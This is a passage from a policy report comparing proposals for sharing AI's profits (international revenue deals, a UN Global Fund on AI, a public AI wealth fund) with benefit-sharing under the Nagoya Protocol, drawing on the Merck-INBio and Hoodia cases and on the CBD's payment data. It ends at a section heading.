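The leader would also have to make its promise believable. If a country closed its own advanced AI programme in return for a share of American AI revenue, and the United States then built a commanding lead, the United States could stop paying and the other country would have neither the money nor the programme. The two sides could proceed in stages, with the country suspending its programme before dismantling it and the United States placing some money with a third party in advance. This would help in ordinary circumstances, but much less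 if one state got so far ahead that no penalty could hurt it. A country giving up a serious AI programme might therefore insist on a say in how the leader developed and used its systems, which the leader would probably find harder to grant than money.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that sharing could make countries that lack their own advanced AI more dependent. They think the rivalry between the United States and China will probably determine who gets what and force other countries to take a side when they choose a supplier. They concede that working with American interests might give some countries access sooner, but think it would concentrate power further. They also object to the word "benefits" because it obscures how much the profits depend on extraction from other places.

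They propose instead that developing countries bargain from whatever strength they have. They suggest India as a possible champion, since it was the largest market open to the big technology companies and the second largest for OpenAI. India could demand the means to build AI as well as permission to use it, and seek deals that also strengthen other developing countries.

Wiaterek and Snoeij's argument about incentives is plausible, but when they wrote in April 2025, there had been too little AI sharing to show whether it created dependence. A country that turned down a sharing deal might also end up buying the same models from the same companies at full price, and so still depend on them. The criticism is therefore strongest against deals with restrictive conditions, such as a ban on building rival models or a requirement to use only the provider's cloud. GovAI also warns about such conditions.

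### International promises and payments

In early 2025, GovAI judged that no existing initiative was large or inclusive enough to count as a global benefit-sharing scheme. This was still true in late 2026, although governments had by then discussed one at length.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power, as reported in UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In the speech, published by the United Nations, he said the $3 billion target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. Nvidia makes $3 billion in profit in a little over four days at its most recent rate.

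Guterres had explained the reasoning behind the fund in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries typically have unreliable connections, little computing power and few experts, while tier 4 countries develop leading models. To reach tier 1, a country needs a minimum of computing power, data and skills, and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. It also needs a national strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024.

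According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, an initial $1–3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding voluntarily. Companies, including the technology company in Guterres's comparison, would be a potential source of investment but would have no obligation to pay.

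In May 2026, Narayanan and Danish's policy brief *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* urged the UN to build on the summit's momentum. The obvious place to do so was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that the General Assembly had created in August 2025. GovAI had suggested it as a venue for working out benefit-sharing. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The South Centre was still asking governments there to establish the proposed fund.

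In the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs found broad agreement that gaps in computing power, data and skills persisted and that closing them required "sustained investment". But the conclusions include no funding amount, payer or deadline. The Dialogue's next session is due in New York in May 2027.

The two leading AI powers want different things from such forums. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). China has started a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which had 29 signatory countries at its launch in July (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). This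 looks much like the competition for partners that Wiaterek and Snoeij predicted.

Donors have paid into a much smaller UN trust fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund. The UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows $8.58 million in contributions by the end of 2025, including $1.42 million that year. The total is about 0.3% of the target for the Global Fund. The largest donor was the Gates Foundation, with $2 million. No AI company contributed, and neither did the American or Chinese government. Only some of the money was for AI. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) describes work on AI governance alongside projects on public digital systems, open-source software and cooperation between cities.

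National aid programmes have delivered more. Germany's development ministry (BMZ) funds FAIR Forward, which reported training more than 256,000 people in Africa and Asia, according to the *UNDP BMZ 2026 Implementation Snapshot*. That figure does not measure how much people learned or whether they found a use for it.

The largest sums have mostly been announced but not yet delivered. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026, and in October they were preparing to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). Whitehead (2026) reported in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that they planned to start with five countries. The initiative aims to mobilise money, which doesn't mean it has that money to give away. Finance for AI projects can include loans that recipients must repay and investments that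 investors expect to profit from. Earlier pledges include $100 million from the United States in 2024 for AI in developing countries, and a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, which was to include an innovation lab in Nairobi.

### Public wealth funds at home

Politicians have been bolder about sharing AI's proceeds with their own citizens. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law that would give the public half of the largest American AI companies through a fund. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reported that the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay a first annual dividend of 5%, or about $1,000 for everyone in the United States. An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that harmed the public. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth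 fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reported that most Americans polled the following month supported making AI companies hand over half their stock.

The British MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). Neither his proposal nor Sanders's had led to any dividend payments by late 2026.

AI companies have also published ideas for spreading the gains. But Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned a large share of an AI company would have a financial reason to regulate it lightly. This conflict of interest would be smaller for a fund that owned shares but had no part in regulation.

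If the dividend is meant to pay people for the material used to train AI models, an American fund would leave out many of them, because they live outside the United States. The same 5% dividend, about $350 billion a year, would come to roughly $42 per person if it were split equally among everyone in the world.

The Windfall Trust is a project associated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. It takes up the international version of the idea and shares its name with one of the distributors that O'Keefe and colleagues outlined. The clause has no known signatories, so the trust has no windfall profits to distribute.

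## How does a benefit-sharing agreement over a genetic resource work?

Most AI benefit-sharing schemes are still proposals, but countries and companies were signing contracts over genetic resources before the CBD. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a contract is one step in a procedure that begins with an application to a government and may end, many years later, with a payment.

### From the forest to the product

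Suppose a company in Germany wants to study a shrub that grows in Ethiopia, hoping to make a skin cream from it. Both countries are parties to the Protocol, so the company has to satisfy Ethiopia's rules before it collects the shrub, and it may later have to show the German authorities that it did. The article numbers below refer to the treaty text from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office.

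The company first needs to find out whom to ask. Under Article 13, each country names a national focal point to explain the procedure and at least one competent national authority that can grant access. An application can stall immediately if the country has no working system. Côte d'Ivoire received requests to legalise earlier access, mainly from institutions with collections of biological material, but had no law for processing them, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026).

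The company next needs prior informed consent. Article 6 requires this by default, though a country can waive it, and 21 Parties said they had. The authority can refuse consent, and Malaysia's law lists the possible grounds, which include food security and environmental harm. Indigenous and local communities must also agree if national law gives them the right to grant access to the plant, and Article 7 sets a similar rule for their knowledge of it. If a healer told the company that the shrub soothed burns, the company might need the consent of the healer's community as well as the government's.

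The company and the provider then negotiate mutually agreed terms. Article 6 requires these to be in writing and suggests subjects such as patents, disputes and changes in the user's purpose. The Protocol sets no minimum payment, and talks can fail over the price. Peru asks for 15% of net sales for the use of traditional knowledge and reported that users found this too high, which may have made agreements harder to reach. In Cameroon, the applicant can also run out of time, because consent lasts only a year and the permit requires both valid consent and agreed terms.

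Once both are in place, Article 6 requires the provider country to issue a permit and notify the ABS Clearing-House, an online register. Under Article 17, a permit on the register becomes an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. The certificate names the issuing authority, the provider, the user and the material, and states whether the use is commercial. It confirms that consent and terms exist but need not include the terms, so a German official could see that the company had a contract without learning what it had promised to pay.

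Parties reported issuing about 24,250 permits, but by March 2026 the register held only 6,269 certificates, from 34 Parties. Some permits did not qualify for a certificate, for instance because no terms had been agreed, and some governments had not yet published theirs.

After the shrub reaches Germany, the company may have to report to a checkpoint. Article 17 requires each country to designate at least one checkpoint, which collects information about consent, terms and use and passes it to the provider country. A checkpoint can be a patent office, a research funder or an agency that approves products for sale.

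Morgera, Tsioumani and Buck (2015) explain in *Unraveling the Nagoya Protocol* that developing countries wanted patent offices to be compulsory checkpoints, because companies usually apply for patents before they start earning. Some industrialised countries refused, and the final text lets each country choose. This leaves gaps. For example, if a country's only checkpoint is its patent office, a company that keeps its recipe secret will never have to pass through one.

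If the cream sells, the company owes what it agreed to pay. The provider usually depends on the company to report its own sales, and under Article 17 countries need only encourage reporting clauses. If the company doesn't pay, the provider has to enforce the contract through a court or an arbitrator. Article 18 requires countries to make legal recourse available, but few have experience of such disputes. When a payment reaches Ethiopia, Ethiopian law gives the local community its share first and puts the rest into a fund for conservation and community knowledge.

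### What one contract pays

Ethiopia reported the terms of one agreement without naming the company or the plant. The company paid $50,000 up front and owed a $2,000 annual licence fee, plus a 3.5% royalty on net profits.

If the product never sells, Ethiopia receives the $50,000 and then $2,000 for each year the licence lasts, or $70,000 over ten years. If the product earns $1 million a year in net profit, a royalty of $35,000 brings the annual payment to $37,000. Five years of research followed by ten such years of sales would bring Ethiopia $430,000, while the company would make $10 million in net profit.

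A royalty on net profits also gives the company some control over what it owes, because the company deducts its costs first. Like the windfall clause, it yields nothing while the company is making a loss. Peru's rate for traditional knowledge applies to sales, which avoids this problem, but it can be too high for a product with thin margins. If the cream made its $1 million profit on sales of $10 million, Ethiopia's royalty would be $35,000, or 0.35% of sales, while Peru's 15% would be $1.5 million, more than the entire profit.

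The up-front fee is the only large sum that does not depend on success, so a government that doubts the product will sell should care about it most. Ethiopia reported earning just $71,022 from all its agreements, though it said exchange-rate changes had made this figure look too low.

### Merck and INBio

The most famous early contract was made without a treaty. In September 1991, eight months before governments adopted the CBD, the American drug company Merck announced an agreement with Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute (INBio), a private non-profit body. INBio would supply chemical extracts from wild plants, insects and microbes. In return, according to Utne Reader's *Pharmaceutical Giant Shares the Wealth*, Merck would provide $1.14 million over two years for research and sampling, technical help and training, and royalties on any product. INBio would pass on 10% of the up-front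 money and half of any royalties to the country's national parks.

*Conservationists or corsairs*, a critical account by the campaign group GRAIN, adds that Merck got the exclusive right to evaluate and develop the samples, and puts the royalty at 5%. The rate is uncertain because INBio kept many of its agreements confidential.

INBio's director, Rodrigo Gámez, suggested in 1992 that such work could bring Costa Rica more than the $300 million a year it normally earned from coffee. Merck's budget came to $570,000 a year. The World Resources Institute's *Biodiversity Prospecting* was more cautious and called the arrangement a promising pilot that others should learn from but not copy.

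Lesser and Krattiger note that Merck renewed the agreement in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so it presumably valued the samples. But the agreement never produced royalties. Hammond (2015), in *Amid controversy and irony, Costa Rica's INBio surrenders biodiversity collections and lands*, reports that Merck had left by 2008 and gave away its library of natural compounds in 2011. By 2015 INBio could no longer afford to look after its 3.5 million specimens and handed them to the state. The government also agreed to buy the institute's theme park for about $9.35 million. The ministry paying for INBio's land oversaw the parks agency, which had expected to receive half of INBio's royalties.

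Hammond was writing for the Third World Network, which is critical of these contracts, and INBio also lost money on a theme park. But Costa Rica's government came to a similar view of the drug contracts. It told the CBD Secretariat that its 1990s agreements had not produced significant benefits, and that it had since turned to cosmetics, herbal medicines and supplements, which reach the market sooner.

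INBio earned no royalties from its agreement with Merck, despite having skilled negotiators, a supportive government and a partner that kept renewing the agreement. This disappointing result doesn't imply that anyone cheated. Better contract terms would have helped only if they had required Merck to pay more of the money upfront.

### Hoodia and the San

The San people of the Kalahari have long eaten hoodia, a cactus-like succulent, to hold off hunger. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a South African state research body, began studying the country's edible plants in 1963 and filed its first provisional hoodia patent in January 1994, according to *Chronology*, a timeline in a scholarly book on the plant. The CSIR then partnered with Phytopharm, a London-listed company, which brought in the drug company Pfizer in 1998 to develop an obesity treatment.

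The San knew nothing about the patent until 2001, according to GRAIN. British newspapers reported the story that year, and the San authorised a council to negotiate for them. The CSIR already held its South African patent by then, so the San could negotiate for a share of any later benefits but not over whether to consent.

The two sides signed an agreement in March 2003. The San would get 8% of the milestone payments that the CSIR received from its licensee as development progressed, and 6% of the CSIR's royalties, according to *Leveraging Economic Growth through Benefit Sharing*, a case study from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The San's lawyer, Roger Chennells, expected about 12 million rand ($1.6 million) over the first three or four years, and up to that much every year if things went well.

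These percentages are smaller than they look, because they applied only to the CSIR's own income. The consumer goods company Unilever later committed about £10 million to Phytopharm in two stages. If Phytopharm had passed a tenth of that to the CSIR as milestone payments, the San would have received £80,000. Slides from Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group, put the San's royalty at between 0.03% and 1.2% of net sales, or between $30,000 and $1.2 million on sales of $100 million. The top figure would be reached only if the CSIR collected a fifth of net sales in royalties, which seems unlikely.

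The San also had no right to claim co-ownership of the patent, and they agreed not to contest it or make a competing deal. This tied their income to a single chain of companies, which soon began to withdraw. Pfizer dropped hoodia in July 2003, four months after the signing. Unilever took it up in December 2004 and dropped it in November 2008, and Phytopharm returned the licence to the CSIR in 2010. No product reached the market under the licence.

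The San did not accept Unilever's reasons for leaving. Three years after it left, their council said that Unilever had relied on inaccurate data about the plant's active ingredient, according to *Kalahari tribe throws weight at Unilever over hoodia rejection* (Starling, 2011).

The San set up a trust in 2004 and received the first payments under the contract in 2005, according to UCT News' *EEU expertise for touchstone project*. The publicity also created a separate trade in raw hoodia, described in a Convention on Biological Diversity case study. The contract gave the San a share of the CSIR's income but nothing from that trade, so they made another agreement with the growers.

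### Why so much depends on the contract

Morgera and colleagues explain that the treaties leave the actual sharing to the contract because they bind states, while private companies and institutions do most of the work with genetic resources. The parties can then adjust the rate to the product, since a rate that suits a drug may be far too high for soap. But the result depends heavily on who is bargaining.

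The company usually knows more about what the material might be worth, and it later keeps the accounts. Handling an application can require experts in biodiversity law, genetics and contract negotiation, and the Convention on Biological Diversity analysis notes that regulators may be short of all three. Some governments also said they lacked good ways to check whether users were keeping to their terms. The San had a lawyer and considerable public sympathy, but they were negotiating with a body that already owned the patent.

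A provider may have competitors. If the shrub also grows in Kenya, the German company can go wherever the terms are cheaper. Article 11 asks countries that share a resource to "endeavour to cooperate", but does not oblige them to charge the same price. Morgera and colleagues discuss one reading under which the user's country can accept a certificate without checking whether the country that issued it had a good claim to the material.

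### What the user's country has to enforce

Article 15 of the Protocol requires the user country to support the provider's rules. Each country must take measures to "provide" that people within its jurisdiction use material only if they obtained consent and agreed terms, where the provider's law requires these. Negotiators chose "provide" over the stronger word "ensure". Each country must also act against users who break those measures, and cooperate as far as possible when another country alleges a violation.

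Morgera and colleagues read the article as requiring the user's country, at a minimum, to check that consent and terms formally exist. Germany does not have to apply Ethiopian law, impose Ethiopian penalties, judge whether 3.5% is a fair royalty, or find out whether the company has paid it. If the provider country has no access rules, the user's country has nothing to check. A poor country that has not managed to pass a law therefore gets little help from the countries where companies use its plants.

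The European Union's version of this duty is Regulation 511/2014. Users must "exercise due diligence" to check that they obtained material legally and share benefits on agreed terms. This duty to take care is weaker than a duty to guarantee the result. National authorities collect declarations from researchers during the research and from users at the final stage of product development. The company making the cream would have to find out what Ethiopia required and declare that it had complied.

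German officials have found several users who could not at first produce evidence of consent and agreed terms. They fined two, and the others obtained the documents afterwards. In some other cases, officials had to drop the proceedings because the provider countries did not answer when asked whether their rules applied. Enforcement in the user's country can therefore depend on a reply from the provider country. Britain, which now runs its own system, has sent 12 advisory letters.

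Traditional knowledge has even weaker protection. Article 16 repeats most of Article 15 for knowledge, but the provisions on checkpoints and certificates mention only genetic resources, which Morgera and colleagues call "a serious loophole". A treaty that governments adopted at WIPO in May 2024 may partly close it by requiring patent applicants to name the community whose knowledge their invention is based on, if they know which community that is. Such a rule would probably have required the CSIR to name the San in its application. But naming a community does not entitle it to payment, and patent offices would not have to verify what applicants wrote. Only three countries had ratified the treaty when the CBD Secretariat published its analysis in May 2026.

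### How much of the machinery exists

The Secretariat twice counted how many of the Protocol's Parties had set up each part of the system. The Protocol had 105 Parties at the first count and 142 at the second.

| | February 2018 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws or other measures on ABS | 75 (71%) | 110 (78%) |
| At least one competent national authority | 57 (54%) | 105 (74%) |
| At least one checkpoint | 29 (27%) | 65 (46%) |

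These figures slightly overstate how widely the Protocol has been implemented. Of the 110 Parties with ABS measures, 44 said they needed more before they could fully implement it. The other 66, fewer than half of all Parties, considered their measures sufficient.

Checkpoints are the weakest part. Nearly all the Parties in the group that includes Western Europe have one, but about two-thirds of those in Africa and three-quarters of those in Asia and the Pacific do not. The gap in Asia matters because large research industries there also use genetic resources. Only 33 Parties said that their checkpoints had received any information from users, and 15 had published the resulting notices, 371 in all.

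Nineteen Parties reported dealing with users who had broken the rules on genetic resources. The number could be low because most users comply, or because so few checkpoints receive any information that many violations go unnoticed.

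## How much have these agreements delivered?

Since the Nagoya Protocol took effect in 2014, governments have reported receiving about $53 million for access to their genetic resources and the traditional knowledge that goes with them. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity published this estimate in May 2026. In its previous review, in 2018, it found the data too inconclusive to give a figure.

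India received $34.6 million, Costa Rica $5.3 million and South Africa $4.6 million. The Secretariat puts their combined share of the total at 82%. Only 23 countries gave an amount, and ten of them reported less than $100,000 each. Countries had issued about 24,250 permits, so the total averages roughly $2,200 per permit, though some countries had issued permits only for non-commercial research.

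### How reliable is the figure?

By March 2026, 96 of the Protocol's 142 Parties had filed a national report. Governments could give monetary amounts as a total for the reporting period in that report, and as yearly figures in a separate report on the CBD. Some gave different information in the two reports, and governments used various currencies and covered different years. In some cases, it was also unclear whether a country's total already included payments for traditional knowledge.

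The Secretariat converted the amounts to dollars at each year's average exchange rate. It then calculated the lowest and highest totals consistent with the reports and averaged the two. Its figures are slightly inconsistent, because the amounts for the three leading countries add up to 84% of $53 million, not 82%.

The true amount is probably higher. Many governments had no system for tracking payments, and others treated the information as confidential. South Africa left out money that companies paid directly to the people who harvest plants. The Secretariat had earlier told a CBD meeting that there was no global approach to measuring these benefits.

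In July 2026, Van Vooren and Gevrenova, of the law firm Covington & Burling, made their own count from 103 national reports and found that 22 countries had received about $54 million in total. Their count is a useful check on the Secretariat's arithmetic, but it relies on the same governments' reporting. They calculate that the money came to $6.2 million a year over an average reporting period of about eight and a half years. That is about $280,000 a year for each country that received anything, or $96,000 for each of the 65 reporting countries that had an ABS law.

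They compare this with the shortfall in biodiversity funding, which governments estimated in 2022 at $200 billion a year. The payments would have to grow about 32,000-fold to fill it. The comparison is a little unfair to the Protocol, which was also meant to establish that countries have a right to a share. But its supporters had hoped that benefit-sharing would help pay for conservation, and at this scale it cannot pay for much.

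### What compliance costs

According to Van Vooren and Gevrenova, multinationals commonly spend far more on complying with ABS rules than on sharing benefits. A large company may have to work out which of more than 100 national laws apply to its samples, track the samples through its laboratories, and satisfy officials in both the provider's country and its own. They estimate that compliance costs a large company between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year, and costs a few companies more than $10 million. One of those few would spend more in a year than all the reporting countries together received.

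The authors base these estimates on their own legal practice and do not name the companies or break down the costs. Both advise industry, and Van Vooren represents it on the steering committee of the UN fund that seeks companies' contributions. Their firm also sells the kind of advice that makes up part of the cost. Still, the estimates could be several times too high without changing the conclusion much, because twenty companies spending half a million dollars each would together spend more than the $6.2 million.

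Van Vooren and Gevrenova also take this spending as evidence that companies are not avoiding their obligations. This is less convincing, because companies that hire specialist lawyers are probably the ones most inclined to comply, and a company that ignores the rules has no reason to pay for advice on them. With so few working checkpoints, governments cannot easily find out how many companies ignore the rules.

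Governments have costs too. Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration between 2020 and May 2025. Van Vooren and Gevrenova put this at 16% of the $2 million that Brazil reported receiving, but Brazil received that money over about 25 years. At its average rate of $80,000 a year, it would have received only about $430,000 over the same period as the spending. Its income was probably uneven, so the real proportion is uncertain, but 16% looks too low.

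### Training, laboratories and jobs

Countries were much more likely to report non-monetary benefits. Of the 74 Parties that require consent for access, 59 (80%) said they had received some. Research results and other information were the most common kind, reported by 56 Parties, then joint research or publications (51) and training (47). Access to technology was reported by 32.

In Malawi, foreign partners trained researchers in genomic analysis and paid for several PhD and master's students, including their tuition, research costs and laptops. Costa Rica has received the final results of 99 research projects since 2020. Ethiopia received very little cash, but its agreement over East African sandalwood created more than 130 permanent jobs. The project also paid for the electricity that pumps water for the village of Lemat day and night. Once the tree was worth money, people set up nurseries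 to replant it.

A dollar total leaves out all of this, and several governments complained that people undervalue such benefits. But the 80% shows only how many countries received something, so a country that got one workshop counts the same as one that got a laboratory and ten PhDs. The jobs in Ethiopia may also have come more from the sandalwood business than from the benefit-sharing rules, since a company that buys a plant in bulk will usually employ people to grow or process it.

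Joint publications can also leave scientists from the provider country in supporting roles. *The research contribution of the Schistosomiasis Collection at the Natural History Museum* examines papers that used a London collection of samples related to schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Researchers from sub-Saharan Africa and other poorer regions were reasonably well represented among the papers' authors, but few were first, last or corresponding author, the positions that usually go to the people who led the work.

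Indigenous peoples and local communities have received less. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB), which represents them in CBD negotiations, expressed concern in its *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (2026) that governments had made only "moderate progress" on traditional knowledge. It asked governments to do more training and wanted the Parties' draft decision to require the "full and effective participation" of indigenous peoples when governments design access procedures and exchange lessons.

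The national reports support this concern. Sixty-nine Parties have indigenous peoples or local communities in their territory, but only ten reported any money from traditional knowledge, and 27 reported non-monetary benefits from it. Bhutan received $35,539 from agreements over products such as massage balms and a herbal foot soak, and paid $29,096 of it directly to the communities. India said its payments had benefited 10,414 local biodiversity committees. If it had divided its whole $34.6 million equally among them, each would have received about $3,300 over eight years.

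### Why there is so little money

Most samples never become products, so most contracts never reach the stage when large payments are due. Twenty-two Parties reported income from access fees and up-front payments for genetic resources, but only 12 reported any milestone payments, royalties or licence fees. Some governments said they had allowed commercial research but that the companies had nothing to sell yet.

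Part of this problem may be temporary, because a new drug often takes more than ten years to develop and many contracts under the Protocol are younger than that. The Secretariat expects benefits to spread as countries gain experience. However, Costa Rica's drug contracts of the 1990s have brought little in three decades. The country has since turned to products that are quicker to develop, such as cosmetics, but these are usually worth less.

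Even a successful product may be hard to trace to one source. The same species can grow in several countries, and a company may combine material from many species or change its plans after collecting a sample. If each source can claim a royalty, the claims add up, a problem known as royalty stacking. If a cream had ten ingredients and each carried a 3% royalty on the cream's sales, the company would owe 30% of those sales before any other costs.

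Competition between providers, as between Ethiopia and Kenya over the shrub, also keeps prices down. Even a country with good lawyers and a well-run permit office has less bargaining power, because a company may find a similar compound in a different plant.

### What is one more species worth?

*Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research* (Simpson, Sedjo and Reid, 1996) calculated an upper limit on what a drug company should be willing to pay to keep one more species available for research when it already has a great many to choose from. The limit was modest even on favourable assumptions. If useful compounds are common, another species will probably contain something the company can find elsewhere, as it can find caffeine in both coffee and tea, and if they are rare, it will probably contain nothing useful.

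*Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation* (Costello and Ward, 2007) gives the value of an additional species in a search for one product as (pR − c)(1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance that a species yields the product, R is the payoff from success, c is the cost of a test and N is the number of other species. Simpson and colleagues assumed a chance of 12 in a million, a payoff of $450 million, a test cost of $3,600 and 250,000 species.

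Testing one species then brings an expected $5,400 and costs $3,600, for a gain of $1,800. But the company needs an additional species only if all the others fail, and the chance of that is about 5%, so the species is worth about $90 to one search. With 10.52 searches a year forever, discounted at 10% a year, its total value is about $9,400. In western Ecuador, the most species-rich area in the calculation, protecting another hectare saves only about 0.002 of a species, so the hectare is worth about $21 to these searches, and a landowner could easily earn more by clearing it.

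Rausser and Small objected in *Valuing Research Leads* (2000) that companies do not test species at random. Oil companies pay more to drill where the geology looks promising, and biologists also know where to look. A fern that thrives among insects may have evolved a good pesticide, and frogs, which have no shell, often protect themselves with toxins. Companies should pay extra for promising places because searching them first saves the cost of many useless tests. Rausser and Small call this extra payment an information rent, and it would shrink if testing became cheaper.

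Their simulation valued a hectare in western Ecuador at $9,177, more than 400 times the earlier figure. It valued a hectare in Madagascar at $2,961 and one in the Californian hotspot at zero. At the higher values, drug companies might have paid for conservation without a treaty.

Costello and Ward tested this explanation by rerunning Rausser and Small's model with the species-rich areas searched in random order. The value in western Ecuador fell by only 3.7%, to $8,836. Even searching the least promising areas first lowered it only to $8,455. Knowing where to look therefore accounted for very little of the difference, and most of it came from other assumptions.

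| Assumption | Simpson and colleagues | Rausser and Small | Effect on value per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species available to search | 250,000 | 39,605 | 12.5 times higher |
| Effect of more land on the number of species | Each extra hectare adds fewer | Each extra hectare adds the same | 4 times higher |
| Searches per year | 10.52 | 26.43 | 2.5 times higher |
| Cost of testing a species | $3,600 | $914 | 2.5 times higher |
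| Discounting | As intended | Small coding error | 1.1 times higher |

Together these differences multiply the value by 344. The number of species matters most. Rausser and Small counted only species in the hotspots, which raises the chance that all the others fail from about 5% to 62%, and so makes each species much harder to replace.

Costello and Ward pointed out that nobody had properly defended the most important of these numbers. They assembled their own from scientific papers, biodiversity databases, government reports and interviews with laboratories, and concluded that companies' search for new products was unlikely to pay for much conservation. Their conclusion fits the record since 2014 better than the $9,177 figure does.

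A provider could still deserve a substantial payment when a product succeeds, even if one more hectare is worth little. In this model a successful search is worth $450 million, so even a 2% royalty would bring the provider $9 million. The model estimates what a company would pay in advance to protect land it will probably never need, not how the company should share the profits from the rare sample that works.

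### Vogel's cartel

Joseph Henry Vogel, an economist at the University of Puerto Rico who edited *The Biodiversity Cartel*, thinks that providers should stop competing and set royalties together. He treats genes as information, which is expensive to preserve and cheap to copy. If every country that has a species sells access separately, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of collecting a sample, and nothing is left to pay for the habitat.

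*Decision 15/9 and the Nagoya Protocol* (Vogel, Jiménez-Revelles and Maldonado-Ramírez de Arellano, 2024) describes how joint royalties could work under Article 10 of the Protocol, under which countries are to consider a global mechanism for resources that cross borders. Each type of use would have a fixed royalty rate, so a company could not pay less by choosing one country over another. Countries would divide the income according to how much of the species' habitat they contain. For a cancer drug based on the naked mole rat, Ethiopia would receive 45%, Kenya 33% and Somalia 22%. If the royalty were 2%, sales of $1 billion would bring them $9 million, $6.6 million and $4.4 million.

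Vogel and colleagues dismiss attempts to value biodiversity as "hubris at best and self-dealing at worst". They also reject the argument that species are too plentiful for the loss of a few to matter. Cone snails, their example of a source of painkillers, include more than 800 species, and ocean acidification threatens all of them. This is a good objection to calculations that consider the loss of one species at a time, because species that could replace one another may disappear together.

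The scheme deals with competition between countries that share a species, but it would not make more samples succeed. Companies could still switch to another species or to synthetic chemistry if the royalties were too high. The paper's 16 cases are all thought experiments that assume a patented and fully successful product, and the habitat figures came from ChatGPT. A cartel also depends on its members complying. Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that if several communities share valuable knowledge and just one of them discloses it, the knowledge enters the public domain and none of them can charge for it.

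### Did the rules slow research?

Many scientists think the Nagoya Protocol has hindered research. Knauf, Abel and Hallmaier-Wacker (2019), in *The Nagoya protocol and research on emerging infectious diseases*, wrote that microbiologists routinely need to share microbes, deposit them in collections and publish their data. In their experience, the Protocol seemed to have created new barriers to this, although most microbes are widespread and have no monetary value. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* raises a similar concern about foot-and-mouth disease, a viral infection of livestock. Laboratories may spend a lot of time agreeing terms for projects that yield few benefits to share. Scientists in the countries that provide samples could also lose out if foreign colleagues decide that working with them is too much trouble.

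The rules often apply to researchers who aren't developing commercial products. *Responsible Research and Innovation Framework, the Nagoya Protocol* includes a survey of a European marine-biotechnology network, which 42 of its 130 members completed. About 71% of those who replied worked at universities, and 64% of the collections they handled were mainly for taxonomy, the classification of species. The survey was small and most members didn't reply, so it is weak evidence about the whole field, but it suggests why a system built around commercial contracts poorly suits much of the research it covers.

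Permit records are not much better evidence. *Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol in Livestock Sector* examined certificates that Kenya had issued for non-commercial research on its native animals. The identifiable recipients were Kenyan government agencies or research institutes. For one project, which collected blood and a feather from each of 600 vulturine guinea fowl, the recipient was confidential. The certificates don't show whether foreign researchers were put off by the rules, worked through Kenyan partners, or never wanted to apply.

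According to the study of the schistosomiasis collection, some national rules were so restrictive that they hampered researchers inside the country. In some cases this led the government to revise the rules, which is the clearest sign of harm. The harm came partly from how countries applied the Protocol, since the Protocol itself asks them to simplify access for non-commercial research.

Measuring the overall effect would require comparing research in countries with and without strict rules, before and after the rules began. Testimony from frustrated scientists cannot measure it, because other things also restrict sharing. *Global scientific research commons under the Nagoya Protocol* points out, for example, that competition leads scientists to delay releasing their own data. The rules have very likely taken up researchers' time. It is much less certain how many projects they prevented,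 and whether those projects would have helped the provider countries.

Some of this burden came from overestimating what genetic resources would earn. In *The 9th European Conference on Marine Natural Products*, Genilloud, a researcher at the Fundación MEDINA in Spain, listed "wrong expectations about the potential economic returns" among the causes of the field's difficulties. *Biological Diversity in the Patent System* argues that governments' claims of sovereignty and companies' patents depend on what people think biodiversity might be worth, rather than on what it has earned. A government that expects to earn a fortune from its plants has good reason to restrict access to them, even for students who only want to classify them.

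### Forecasts and tracing in the AI proposals

Van Vooren and Gevrenova calculate that Costa Rica has received an average of about $742,000 a year, far below the $300 million or more that INBio's director once suggested. A windfall clause is less vulnerable to such overestimates because it requires no payment until profits reach a stated level. If they never do, little harm results, provided that no government has already planned to spend the money. The $1,000 annual dividend forecast for Sanders's public fund is riskier, since it depends on AI companies keeping their present valuations. The clause also avoids most of the work of tracing profit to a particular plant or page of text, because it counts a company's total profit. Proposals to pay countries for their training data would bring that work back. An AI model learns from an enormous number of documents, so deciding how much of its revenue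 a country's data had earned would probably be harder than deciding what Madagascar was owed for the periwinkle.

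## Do pooled funds paid for by companies do better?

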